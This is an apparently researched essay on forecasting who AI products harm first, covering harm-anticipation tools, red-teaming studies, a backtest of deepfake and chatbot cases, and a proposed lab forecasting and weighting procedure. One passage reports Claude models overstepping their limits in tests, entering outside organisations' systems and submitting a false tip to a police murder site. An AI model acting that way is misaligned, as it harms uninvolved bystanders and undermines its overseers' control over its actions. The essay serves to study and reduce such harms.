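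Lawmakers have also prioritized large single incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a million separate scams would not count, whatever their combined losses.

The argument is a weaker reason not to forecast ordinary harm. A company that learns mainly from use learns from the first people hurt, and a later correction may not help them. Forecasting ordinary harm also calls for different experts. People who study partner abuse or bullying at school could say a good deal about a new image tool, and hiring them would take few people away from testing models for knowledge of viruses. But the two efforts compete for money and managers' attention, so adding forecasts of ordinary harm would leave less for the other testing.

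Frameworks leave ordinary harm to teams that write usage rules, build filters and investigate abuse. OpenAI's entry describes classifiers, content review and responses to patterns of misuse "as they emerge", which means after somebody has tried them. These teams may make good predictions in private, but outsiders cannot check them. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and left it to usage rules and investigations. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, but only where it could cause harm on a severe scale.

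### Machine-made lists of victims

Researchers outside these teams have created methods to help developers think of people they would otherwise overlook, and have tested whether the results are varied, plausible or useful. Nobody has shown that the groups these methods identify are the ones a product later harms, or that developers who use the methods harm fewer people.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI". For a planned use of AI, it combines the people involved with common ways such a system fails. For each combination it generates a short story without an ending, for example about a patient whose illness a program misses. Crowd workers and a language model then describe harms that might follow. In five trial cases they described 4,113 harms, and people and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone. Nine professionals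 who work on responsible AI said AHA! had helped them see harms and affected people they would not have thought of. Some also worried that it would reduce an ethical question to a technical exercise.

A developer with a list of more than 800 harms per case still has to decide which to deal with first. A list that long is also almost impossible to prove wrong, because it will include nearly any later victim.

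Farsight, by Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024), shows developers possible harms while they write instructions for a new AI application. It finds news reports of AI incidents that are similar in meaning to the instructions. A language model then suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. In a study of 42 people who prototype AI applications, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. This is stronger evidence than a favourable opinion of the tool because it measures ability, although a harm that sounds convincing may never happen.

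Language models also learn from what people have written, so one trained on articles from 2018 would probably have put elections near the top of any list of deepfake harms, as most human writers did.

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali try to trace harms to five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as unrepresentative training data or use in a setting the system wasn't designed for. For each application, they list the people involved and separate those who build or run the system from those it merely affects. They illustrate each bias with short stories, and human participants and a language model select the harms they predict would follow. The researchers record the answers in a grid of biases and people. When they applied this method to medical diagnosis and hiring, participants expected the same bias to cause different harms in the two settings. The researchers call the links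 between biases and harms "perceived" because they collected judgments about harms and did not observe any.

ECHO could help a hospital, but it would need changes before anyone used it to predict target harm. It treats poor coverage of a group in the training data as a source of harm to that group. When people use a tool to attack others, poor coverage can instead protect a group by making the tool work less well on its members. VALL-E copied rare accents badly, which made speakers with those accents harder to imitate, whereas DeepNude worked on women because its training pictures were of women. Correcting the imbalance in either tool would have exposed more people.

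### Asking the people who might be hurt

Another approach is to ask ordinary people to imagine the future. In *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked 106 Americans to write short stories about how personal chatbots might help or harm individuals and society. The researchers sorted the effects described in the stories and compared them with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. People with different backgrounds foresaw different effects, which is the main argument for asking them. The stories predate most of the lawsuits over chatbots, so somebody could now check how many writers imagined a character like Brooks, but nobody seems to have done this.

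Lay people also miss some risks. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. The researchers wrote the scenarios from reported incidents, so the study tested whether people could recognise risks, not whether they could imagine them. Participants readily noticed failures visible in the output, such as false statements, but often missed problems caused by developers' earlier choices, such as what data to collect. Someone with this gap in knowledge might imagine a cruel classmate but not realise that a tool already trained on images of thousands of strangers needs only one photograph of the victim. A scenario exercise would probably work better if a developer first explained such facts to the people writing the scenarios.

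Red teaming rarely brings in the same people, though it could. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Testing usually took place just before release, when it was too late to change much. Few of the interviewees drew on research about users. Asked whom they were trying to protect, one said people who believe others easily, another teenagers, and a third only the customers of the company's shopping platform.

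One company recruited outsiders, but it chose aggressive users who were good at attacking the system. They can find ways around a filter but are less likely to know how a fake picture affects the person in it. Another interviewee's team got a model to invent news of a weather disaster. The managers first wondered whether this could promote the product on social media, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop because, he said, they wanted the defenders to win. The interviewees were few, all from one country, and included only two women, so other companies may do better. Still, testers can do little with a list of vulnerable groups if their managers do not want to hear about failures.

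In *Deepfakes, Real Harm*, Arora, Bhatia and Zarzycka argue that developers should design safeguards with survivors and charities. They describe Neeta, a 19-year-old in Delhi who was applying to university in 2019 when a former boyfriend spread fake nudes of her, made with editing software. She could not convince her family or neighbours that they were fake. The community blamed her family for giving her an education and a phone, and made them send her back to their village. A tester in California might foresee embarrassment and perhaps blackmail, but probably not the loss of her education. People who have been through such cases could therefore improve forecasts, particularly of vulnerability.

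Arora and colleagues do not test their proposal. The closest evidence comes from *STAR* (2024), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind. They had people attack a language model with material about particular demographic groups, and some of the people who judged its replies belonged to the group concerned. These judges were more sensitive to harm than the others. This supports including affected groups, but the experiment concerned offensive text and did not test whether members of a group can predict which of them a new product will hurt first.

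Red-teaming also raises an ethical problem, because a survivor who tests whether an image tool can be used for sexual abuse may have to look at pictures like the ones that hurt her. Interviews and scenario writing would avoid much of this and could take place before the developer has a working product.

### RiskLens and the search for precedents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) use records of past harm in *RiskLens*, so they depend less on imagination. Their program takes a description of a new product and searches for the past incidents most relevant to it. They collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies announce their products.

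The language model GPT-4o reads each description and records eight features: the type of technology, the class of model, the field of use, the setting, the scale, the intended users, the way people interact with it, and its output. RiskLens then calculates a relevance score for each pair of product and incident:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for that feature, and 0 if not. The similarity of the two texts is s, the β's are weights, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, as in logistic regression.

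To set the weights, the researchers sampled 50,000 of the roughly 3.35 million possible pairs in their first batch of data. GPT-4o rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as whether the incident fitted the product's context. The researchers rescaled each pair's average rating to between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights until the scores came close to these ratings. Type of technology got the largest weight, 1.178. A match on technology raises a score of 0.5 to about 0.76. A match on intended users, which has a weight of 0.650, raises the same score to about 0.66.

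The researchers compared RiskLens with a generic method that ranks incidents only by how similar their text is to the product's description. For 50 products that had not appeared in training, they had GPT-4o choose the more relevant incident from each pair of recommendations, with no labels showing which method had produced each one. It chose RiskLens's recommendation in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2 percent). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The generic method recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

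They then repeated the test on 150 products from November 2024 to June 2026, all later than the training data. RiskLens won 128 comparisons, or 85.3 percent. The share of products that GPT-4o classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1 to 18 percent by then, so the result suggests that the method can work on new kinds of product.

The test used new products but measured only which past incident seemed more relevant, so it does not show that RiskLens can predict harm. Nobody checked whether criminals later used the email tool for phishing, or who received the messages. The judge, GPT-4o, was also the model whose ratings had trained RiskLens, so its favorable ratings are not surprising. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's in 86 percent of cases. RiskLens therefore seems to find useful precedents, at least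 in the opinion of its makers, but a developer would still have to work out from those precedents who is in danger.

In a further study, 21 graduate students and researchers used RiskLens to assess a product. Afterwards, they rated their plans for assessing risk higher on all 11 measures, though the study had no comparison group. They also pointed out what was missing, including local laws, existing safeguards, and vulnerable groups such as children and older people. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response and retrained the system.

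The extended version won 224 of 245 comparisons with the generic method, or 91.4 percent. The increase from 86.2 percent is hard to interpret because the researchers had also given GPT-4o, which judged the comparisons, new criteria based on the same participants' comments. Some of these criteria covered things the researchers had added to the extended version.

The new feature for vulnerable groups fills an important gap, because none of the original eight recorded who had been hurt. "Intended users" comes closest, but for an app that makes fake nudes of schoolgirls, it would describe the boys who use it. The new feature ranked fifteenth of the 21, with a weight of 0.193, so a match raises a score of 0.5 only to 0.55. This low weight isn't evidence that the victims' identity matters little, because the six criteria behind the original ratings did not ask about victims, and the extended version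 was apparently trained on the same ratings. To make RiskLens find incidents that hurt the same kinds of people, someone would first have to collect ratings that asked about victims.

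## Could the first victims have been predicted?

RiskLens can find past incidents that resemble a new product, but a developer still has to infer from them who will be harmed. The cases since 2017 suggest some rules for doing this, and a backtest can check each rule by applying it to past events using only what people knew before each one. A backtest is quicker than waiting for the next release, but it is much easier to pass because whoever wrote the rule already knew who was harmed.

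### Five predictors

A group seems more likely to suffer early if:

1. people already commit the same abuse against its members by slower or costlier means (precedent);
2. photographs, recordings or texts about its members are plentiful (source material);
3. the tool is cheap and close at hand for the likely attacker (access);
4. neither the law nor anyone nearby does much to protect its members (weak protection);
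5. in the case of user harm, its members use the product most and have the least other support (reliance).

Precedent serves as an unquantified base rate. Source material and weak protection correspond to the suitable target and the missing guardian in routine activity theory, and access affects how many motivated people can act. There is some direct evidence that access matters. *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse* (Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow, 2026) attributes a steep rise in such abuse to tools that require hardly any skill. Many perpetrators interviewed for the Monash University study said AI had made the images easy to create, though saying so also shifted blame away from themselves.

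A single tool can make several kinds of abuse easier, so a forecaster has to apply the predictors to each kind separately. Voice cloning, for instance, helps criminals defraud both companies and grandparents, but the two frauds need different recordings and different amounts of money.

### Five tools

The dates in the table show roughly when a forecaster would have had to commit to an answer.

| Tool and date | What the predictors implied | What experts expected | First victims |
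|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped video, late 2017 | Famous women, in sexual fakes | Mostly politicians, with a few warnings about women | Actresses and singers, and the porn performers whose bodies appeared |
| One-photo undressing, mid-2019 | Women the users knew | Mostly election fakes; Dodge and Johnstone expected abusive partners and stalkers to target women | Mainly private women |
| Voice cloning, early 2019 | Company bosses and finance staff, narrowly ahead of grandparents | No agreed group | Companies, then celebrities |
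| Image editing inside a social network, late 2025 | Women who posted pictures of themselves there | No forecast from xAI; press reports in May had already described women as targets | Mostly women, many of them not famous, and some children |
| Companion chatbots, early 2023 | Heavy users who were lonely, distressed or young | Children and emotionally fragile people, according to Italy's regulator | Distressed adults and teenagers, but also people with no known illness |

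The experts' best-known forecasts about face-swapped video date from 2018, months after the first videos appeared, which gave them an advantage. The predictors point to actresses rather than politicians as the first victims mainly because of who gained access to the tool. Fakes and hours of footage of both groups already existed, but the fall in cost made far more difference to hobbyists than to governments.

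By mid-2019, precedent alone could not have shown whether actresses or acquaintances would be harmed first, because men had already made fakes of both. The source material required would have indicated acquaintances, because one photograph was now enough to make a fake.

The answer is less clear for voice cloning. Suppose each group gets a point for every predictor that held in early 2019. Executives and their finance staff get three: one for precedent, because fraudsters already impersonated bosses by email, one for source material, and one for access, because a single large transfer would repay the cost of the clone. Grandparents get two, one for precedent, because of the older telephone scam, and one for weak protection. A one-point lead is too small for a confident forecast, and giving protection double weight would produce a tie.

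Weak protection may be a poor predictor of who is harmed first. The British energy firm was the earliest known victim even though its insurer covered its whole loss. Protection probably affects vulnerability more than exposure, so it is more useful for predicting who will suffer most.

### Simpler rules

Five predictors are worth using only if they do better than a simpler method. A forecaster could have predicted every time that public figures would be harmed first, that early adopters would be, or that everyone was equally at risk. Precedent alone, which means predicting that the next tool will harm whoever suffered from the same abuse before, is harder to beat. The scores below are 1 for right, ½ for partly right and 0 for wrong.

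| Rule | Face-swapping | Undressing | Voice cloning | Social network | Chatbots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five predictors | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 4 |
| Precedent alone | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 3 |
| Public figures first | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| Early adopters first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Everyone equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Together, the predictors beat precedent alone by one point out of five, which is too little to show that the other four predictors are worth having. The marks are also judgement calls, and a stricter marker could easily take a point off the predictors.

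"Public figures first" gets half a mark for face-swapping because the victims were famous, but the rule is too broad, since it also covers politicians and male actors. *Exploring a potential link between personality traits, sexual assault attitudes* surveyed 213 heterosexual men in Australia and gives the rule some support. It found the men significantly more willing to make deepfake pornography of a celebrity than of someone they knew. On Telegram, users of the undressing bot mostly wanted images of women they knew. These results can both be true, because the Australians were answering questions about hypothetical situations, while the Telegram users had already sought out the tool. A forecaster should give more weight to the Telegram users for that reason.

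The prediction "early adopters first" fails for every kind of target harm, because the early adopters are the attackers. It is true for chatbots, but almost trivially, because only users can suffer user harm. The prediction "everyone equally" gets half a mark for chatbots because nobody has compared the victims with enough other users to rule it out.

A forecast that everyone is equally at risk also does better than the predictors on one RMIT survey result that the table leaves out. It implies that women would be half the victims of sexual fakes. They were about 27 percent in the survey, so this forecast would have been off by 23 percentage points, and a forecast of 90 percent by 63.

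### Where the predictors missed

The failure to predict the male victims in the RMIT survey is the most awkward one, because the warning had already been published. Almost two years before the abuse on X, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) presented the ten-country survey in which men reported more abuse than women. A 2025 survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, covered both real and fake images and found that almost a quarter of respondents had experienced some form of abuse, at equal rates for men and women. Two earlier studies had found more women among the victims, and the paper suggests that the recent growth of sextortion aimed at men may explain the difference.

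A forecaster could have predicted the male victims by treating sextortion as a separate abuse. Sextortion already existed in a form that took more effort because it required real nudes, and ordinary photographs of men are plentiful. But many undressing apps do not work on men, which would have counted against this forecast.

The predictors miss the families of dead celebrities for a different reason. Source material, access and weak protection all applied to Robin Williams, and someone using the predictors might well have listed dead actors before Sora 2 came out. But the person who suffered was his daughter, and to identify her, a forecaster would have had to consider the people close to the person in the video, whom the predictors do not cover.

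Predicting whom chatbots would harm first depends heavily on how the forecaster measures reliance. Measuring it by hours of use would have included Allan Brooks, whom a measure based on diagnoses would have missed. Companies can also see hours of use more easily than loneliness, though many heavy users are presumably fine.

### Companies and a police tip line

None of the five predictors fits AI agents well. These are programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described four incidents in which its models entered the systems of outside organisations during security tests. The models were supposed to attack practice targets. One organisation became a victim because it shared its name with the fictional company in the exercise. Anthropic wrote that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents.

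Something similar happened when Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a Claude model. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

On 18 July 2026 another Claude model, assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic in October, more than eleven weeks later, and responded that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". No family is known to have suffered from this tip. Anthropic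 reported other unintended actions that month, some of them on US government websites, and judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

There are fewer than ten cases so far, so a forecaster who had set a threshold of ten would not yet count this as a first harm. The victims are still instructive because nobody chose them. They were bystanders, as Suzanne Adams was when her son killed her; they had not used the product, and no one had used it against them. Access means little without an attacker, and precedent gives only a weak hint because human hackers have always broken into companies.

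A sixth predictor might help: whom an agent can reach while it works, and whether they would notice. But an agent can reach almost every organisation with a website, and no forecaster could have guessed which one would share a name with a fictional company. Another weakness is that someone thought of this predictor after reading about the incidents.

### Predictors chosen after the events

The same criticism applies to the other five. Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, is a reprint of experiments from 1975 that tested how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. In the first, Israeli students read a short passage about an event few of them would have known, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a final sentence stating that one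 of the outcomes had happened, which was false for most of them.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. A Gurkha victory rose from 21 to 38 percent among students who were falsely told it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events, and in every one, those told an outcome rated it more likely, with its odds roughly doubling on average.

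The outcome students were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1. Something similar happens when people pick predictors from a history. If a deepfake had swung an election in 2018, people would now be listing predictors such as hours of footage of the candidates and too little time for a rebuttal, and these would look just as sensible as the predictors they list for the actual first victims.

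Trying to ignore a known outcome does not reliably prevent hindsight bias. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known. According to *I knew it all along*, a review of later work, the bias persisted even after he told people about it and instructed them to avoid it.

Other researchers have had mixed results replicating his work. FORRT's catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and a moderate effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures. In one of the failures, reported in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no clear difference, though they got a small effect of 0.12 when they combined all their comparisons. The bias may therefore be weaker than the original experiment suggests, at least when people judge obscure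 events they don't care about.

Fischhoff's average still gives a rough correction, which is to halve the odds. Suppose someone now feels that a careful forecaster in 2019 had an 80 percent chance of naming private women as the next victims. Halving those four-to-one odds gives two to one, or 67 percent, which is still a useful forecast but a less impressive one.

The charge of hindsight is only partly right. Routine activity theory dates from 1979, and the arguments based on cheaper attacks and on older abuse of women had both appeared by July 2018, so nobody invented these ideas to fit Grok or the Telegram bot. But someone did choose them from many plausible ideas after seeing which ones worked. A forecaster in 2016 could equally have argued that attackers would target whoever had the most money and power, which is right about voice cloning and wrong about face-swapping.

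Misplaced confidence also causes problems later. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which people who find nothing surprising in the past are repeatedly surprised by what happens next. A developer who concludes from the backtest that the victims were always obvious may not look for the next person in Zelda Williams's position.

### Few cases and broad groups

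Five cases are too few to distinguish a good rule from a lucky one. A worthless rule with an even chance of being right each time would get at least four of the five right 19 percent of the time. If someone tried ten such rules, and the rules succeeded and failed independently, the best one would get at least four right about 87 percent of the time. People have surely considered and dropped more than one rule while thinking about deepfakes, though nobody knows how many.

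The table contains fewer than five independent cases. Three of the tools produce sexual images, mostly of women, so a forecaster who got one right would probably get the others right for the same reason. A fairer count would be one success for images, half a success for voices and half for chatbots.

Adding older cases would be of limited help because a backtest that includes only launches with victims cannot measure false alarms. Tay and Lee Luda are in the record because something went wrong. Hundreds of other products came out in the same years without causing harm that reached the news, and a forecaster using the predictors might have raised false alarms about many of them.

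Another problem is that the predicted groups are so broad. "Women" covers half of humanity, so a forecast that women will be harmed first has a good chance of being right whatever the reasoning behind it. "Women the users know" is not much narrower, because nearly every woman is known to some man with a phone. "Distressed people" can describe almost any chatbot user once a lawyer or journalist has searched their messages for signs of distress.

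A forecaster can be more precise by predicting each group's share of all victims and its members' risk compared with everyone else's. In the Grok pictures that Fontana's team confirmed, about 81 percent of the people looked feminine. If X had as many pictures of men as of women, a woman's risk was about four times a man's. Among members of national parliaments in the EU, women's odds of being found on the sites were 33 times men's. A forecast that only named women would get the same credit in both cases, but a forecast of a fourfold risk would be about right for X and far too low for the parliaments.

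For groups defined by their relationship to the attacker, the group's share of all victims is more informative than each member's risk of being harmed. A 2019 forecast might have said that at least 60 percent of the people undressed by the new tools would know their attacker. That forecast could easily have been wrong, and it would have been more useful to a school than a forecast about women in general. It would have been hard to check, though, because the best evidence is a poll of what the bot's users wanted.

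### What gets into the record

A backtest is only as good as the record of who was harmed first, and reporters strongly influence that record. The energy firm's entry in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 200* rests on a single newspaper report. If the insurer had kept quiet, another case, possibly a family's, would now be recorded as the first. Executives therefore come before grandparents in the table partly because of who had a reason to talk to The Wall Street Journal.

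The agent incidents show that later discoveries can change which victim appears to have been first. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three companies in Anthropic's first announcement had not noticed that anyone had entered their systems. A September entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers those three incidents and dates them between April and July. But a fourth incident, the earliest, took place in January. Anthropic found it last, in August, because its first search had missed some of the records. Anyone who relied on the OECD entry would misidentify the first victim, even though Anthropic was publishing what it found.

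Some victims stay out of the record because researchers do not look for them. *Judgements of Deepfake Sexual Abuse Victims Differ as a Function of Facial Versus Body Likenesses* concerns the people whose bodies appear under someone else's face, most of whom are sex workers. According to the paper, research on deepfake victims deals only with the people whose faces appear. In its experiment, 321 participants who read short case descriptions blamed victims whose bodies were used more than those whose faces were used, and expected them to suffer less. The predictors should have pointed to these women in 2017, since pornography is source material by definition and few people were inclined to protect the performers. Yet a forecast that named them would get no credit for doing so in a backtest against Deeptrace's figures.

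How much harm people perceive may also depend on the victim's sex and race. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, tested this in November 2024 with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw one nude image of a Black, East Asian or white man or woman who did not exist. Participants had to imagine that somebody had taken a clothed photograph from the person's social media page, used an app to remove the clothes and shared the result. They rated the harm to the victim on a scale from 1 to 5.

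Participants rated making the image as more harmful to women than to men, with averages of 4.17 and 4.04. For sharing it, the averages were 4.22 and 4.07. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating for a female victim would exceed one for a male victim only about 55 percent of the time. The participants' own sex mattered more. For making the image, men gave an average rating of 3.98 and women gave 4.23.

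The victim's race made no difference overall, but it did among Americans judging female victims. They rated the harm from making the image at 3.78 for the Black woman, 4.05 for the East Asian woman and 4.11 for the white woman. The gap between the Black and white women is more than twice as large as the one between women and men. It is also less certain, because it appeared in only one country and only for making the image, with no comparable result for sharing it. About 80 percent of the participants were white. Each combination of sex and race had a single picture, so the particular faces could have affected the ratings, though Eaton and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for how old, attractive and realistic the people looked.

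The experiment cannot show that participants were wrong about how the sexes differ. Real women may well suffer more from such a picture, because other people judge them more harshly. But the scenario was identical for every victim, so participants must have been applying a general belief about men and women to an individual. PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies* similarly reports that people judged fakes more leniently when the victims were men or celebrities.

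If editors, police officers and the people who maintain databases share these beliefs, they will record too few male victims and, in the United States, too few Black women. Nobody has tested whether they do. The bias between the sexes is small and unlikely to explain why men are so rare in the image counts. Some of those counts also did not depend on anyone's sympathy, since Deeptrace's staff looked at the videos themselves and the audits of parliaments searched for every member by name. The bias could matter more in borderline cases, such as when several victims have come forward and a reporter has room for only one story.

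### Predictions before the next releases

A fair test would avoid most of these problems by starting before the outcome. Forecasters would choose a set of upcoming releases, including products that look harmless, and publish a forecast for each. They would define the groups narrowly enough that someone else could sort the victims into them. They would also publish what the simpler rules implied alongside each forecast, so that nobody could later pick a weaker comparison. Someone with no stake in the predictors would then grade the forecasts, using the Brier score for the probabilities.

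Forecasters need to choose the record they will check a forecast against as carefully as they make the forecast. For fake sexual images, they could name both a survey and a count of images and give separate figures for each, because the two kinds of source differ on how much men are affected.

Publishing a forecast can also make it false. If a developer reads that schoolgirls are at risk and blocks pictures of them, the girls may be safe and the forecaster will get a bad score. To avoid this, forecasters could make the prediction conditional on the safeguards announced at release, or focus on openly published models, whose developers cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded. Forecasters worried about giving attackers ideas could deposit the forecast with a third party and open it a year later.

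We would need to test a rule on about ten releases to learn much about whether it works. A rule with an even chance of being right each time would get at least eight out of ten right about 5 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for at least four out of five. The releases would also have to differ, because ten image generators would mostly test the same prediction about women.

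## How a lab could run a forecast weighted towards the people most exposed

Outside forecasters can only publish a prediction and wait. The lab that makes a product can also change it, and knows before anyone else what the product can do. A lab that wanted to protect the people most exposed could take six steps:

1. Describe what the release makes cheaper, faster or easier.
2. List the groups it could harm, using past incidents and the experience of helplines, schools and fraud units.
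3. Ask forecasters and affected people, separately, how likely each harm is.
4. Decide in advance which safeguard or delay each level of risk will trigger.
5. Publish as much of the forecast as is safe.
6. Score the forecast 30, 90 and 365 days after release.

No developer seems to have taken all six, though most of them have some precedent.

### From description to score

The description should compare the new product with whatever people already use, in money, time, skill and source material. Developers make a similar comparison when they assess weapons risks. They run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than others do without it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions tests of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. A lab could test an image tool in the same way, by timing volunteers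 as they make a convincing, fully clothed fake of a colleague who has agreed to it.

Templates for reviewing harm before release are also common. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) lists several, including one from Microsoft. (RAI is short for responsible AI, and the title suggests why a template may not be enough.)

A team can take the first groups on its list from past incidents. RiskLens, Tang and colleagues' program for finding precedents, shows five incidents per product by default, with ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency that users can change. These ratings help a team decide what to discuss, but they have no deadline, so later events cannot prove them wrong.

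Frontline workers can tell a lab about exposed people whom no reporter has met. *How AI is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, a paper for UN Women by Cerise, Lentz and colleagues (2025), points out that AI can link scattered information about someone who has tried to stay anonymous. This endangers women hiding from stalkers or former partners. Workers in a women's refuge would think of these women immediately, but the developers of a search product might not.

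Helplines hear only from people who call. Arora and colleagues write that blame from their families and a lack of affordable legal help discourage many young women in the Global South from reporting sexual deepfakes. They want credible local intermediaries to inform the response, and a lab could ask those intermediaries which victims never call. The list also needs one entry for bystanders and relatives and another for everyone else, so that a victim nobody thought of still counts against the forecast.

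Forecasters and affected people should give their probabilities separately because people tend to shift their estimates towards the first number they hear. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, deals with this by collecting experts' estimates anonymously, showing them the group's answers and letting them revise. A lab could add survivors and helpline staff to the panel, and ask them for probabilities as well as stories or ratings. They may overestimate the risk because they mostly see the cases that went badly, while forecasters who have never met a victim may underestimate it. Tantalaki and colleagues warn that assessors' own biases can narrow the range of harms they consider, which is another reason to keep both sets of answers.

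OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to thresholds, but only for catastrophic abilities, so doing the same for scams or fake nudes would be new. The lab would have to set its thresholds before it saw the probabilities, or it would be tempted to pick ones that the product barely passes.

Developers already publish risks in system cards, so the fifth step would mainly add numbers and dates. No large lab seems to have scored a forecast of ordinary harm on a schedule, and doing so is difficult because the harm may not be visible in existing records. Suppose a lab expects an image tool to harm 200 people in a certain group in its first year, 40 of them in the first month, and one victim in ten phones a helpline. The helpline would get about four extra calls that month. If it already takes about 50 calls a month about similar abuse, that number will commonly vary by seven or so through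 chance alone, so nobody will notice four more. The lab would have to arrange beforehand for helpline staff to ask callers which tool the abuser had used.

The three dates suit different harms. X users were misusing Grok's image editing within days, so scoring the forecast after 30 days would have included that harm. Dependence on a chatbot can take weeks or months to develop, and records of harm can take even longer to appear. In August, for example, Anthropic found an incident that its model had caused in January. The lab should therefore score its 30-day forecast again after a year, adding the cases discovered since.

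### The weighted total

To compare groups, the lab can put its estimates into a formula:

weighted harm = sum over groups of (exposure weight × number of people × probability × severity)

The probability is how much the release raises a given group member's chance of being harmed within a year. Severity measures how bad the harm is for one victim, on a scale where 4 is four times as bad as 1. The exposure weight makes harm to a more exposed or worse-off group count for more, and a weight of 1 changes nothing.

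The figures in this example are invented. A new tool lets criminals make phone calls in a convincing human voice. Group A consists of a million ordinary bank customers. Group B consists of 10,000 people who have lost money to fraud before and whose names criminals sell to one another.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Probability of harm | 0.001 | 0.02 |
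| Severity | 1 | 4 |
| Expected victims | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected harm, unweighted | 1,000 | 800 |
| Expected harm per member | 0.001 | 0.08 |

Group A has the higher total expected harm, at 1,000 against 800 for group B, but a member of group B bears 80 times the expected harm of a member of group A. Any weight on B's total above 1.25 puts B first, because 1.25 × 800 = 1,000.

This break-even weight is probably the most useful number in the example. People who disagree about ethics may never agree on an exact weight, but they only need to decide whether harm to someone in B should count at least a quarter more than the same harm to someone in A. If the break-even weight had been 50, almost everyone would have put A first.

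The probabilities can affect the ranking as much as the weight does. Suppose the 0.02 for group B is a compromise between 0.01 from forecasters and 0.04 from staff at a fraud helpline, calculated as the geometric mean (the square root of their product). With the forecasters' figure, B's total is 400 and it would need a weight of 2.5 to draw level. With the helpline's figure, the total is 1,600 and B comes first without any weight. If the lab reported only the compromise, readers couldn't see that the ranking depends on whose estimate is used. Quietly dropping the helpline's estimate would decide the ranking without any discussion of ethics.

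The ranking alone also doesn't determine which safeguard to build. If a month's work could prevent either a tenth of the harm to A (100 units) or half of the harm to B (400 units), the lab should start with B even if it gives everyone a weight of 1. Small groups that someone can identify in advance are often easier to protect, for example by warning their banks, so a lab that ranks groups only by total harm will tend to neglect ways of helping them that take little work.

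### Choosing the weights

Some governments weight costs and benefits by income when they assess a policy, because losing £100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. The British Treasury's guide to appraising policies, the Green Book, has long described a formula for such distributional weights:

weight = (median income ÷ person's income)^1.3

Someone with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and someone with twice the median gets about 0.4. If A's members earn the median and B's members earn half of it, B's total rises from 800 to about 1,970. These weights are politically contested. US federal guidance allowed similar weighting from 2023 until the Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025.

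Income weights correct for the fact that money is a poor measure of wellbeing. Prioritarianism, a view that the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in the 1990s, goes further by holding that preventing the same loss of wellbeing matters more the worse off the person is. It does not specify how much more, so a lab would have to choose a number, such as 1.5, and defend it.

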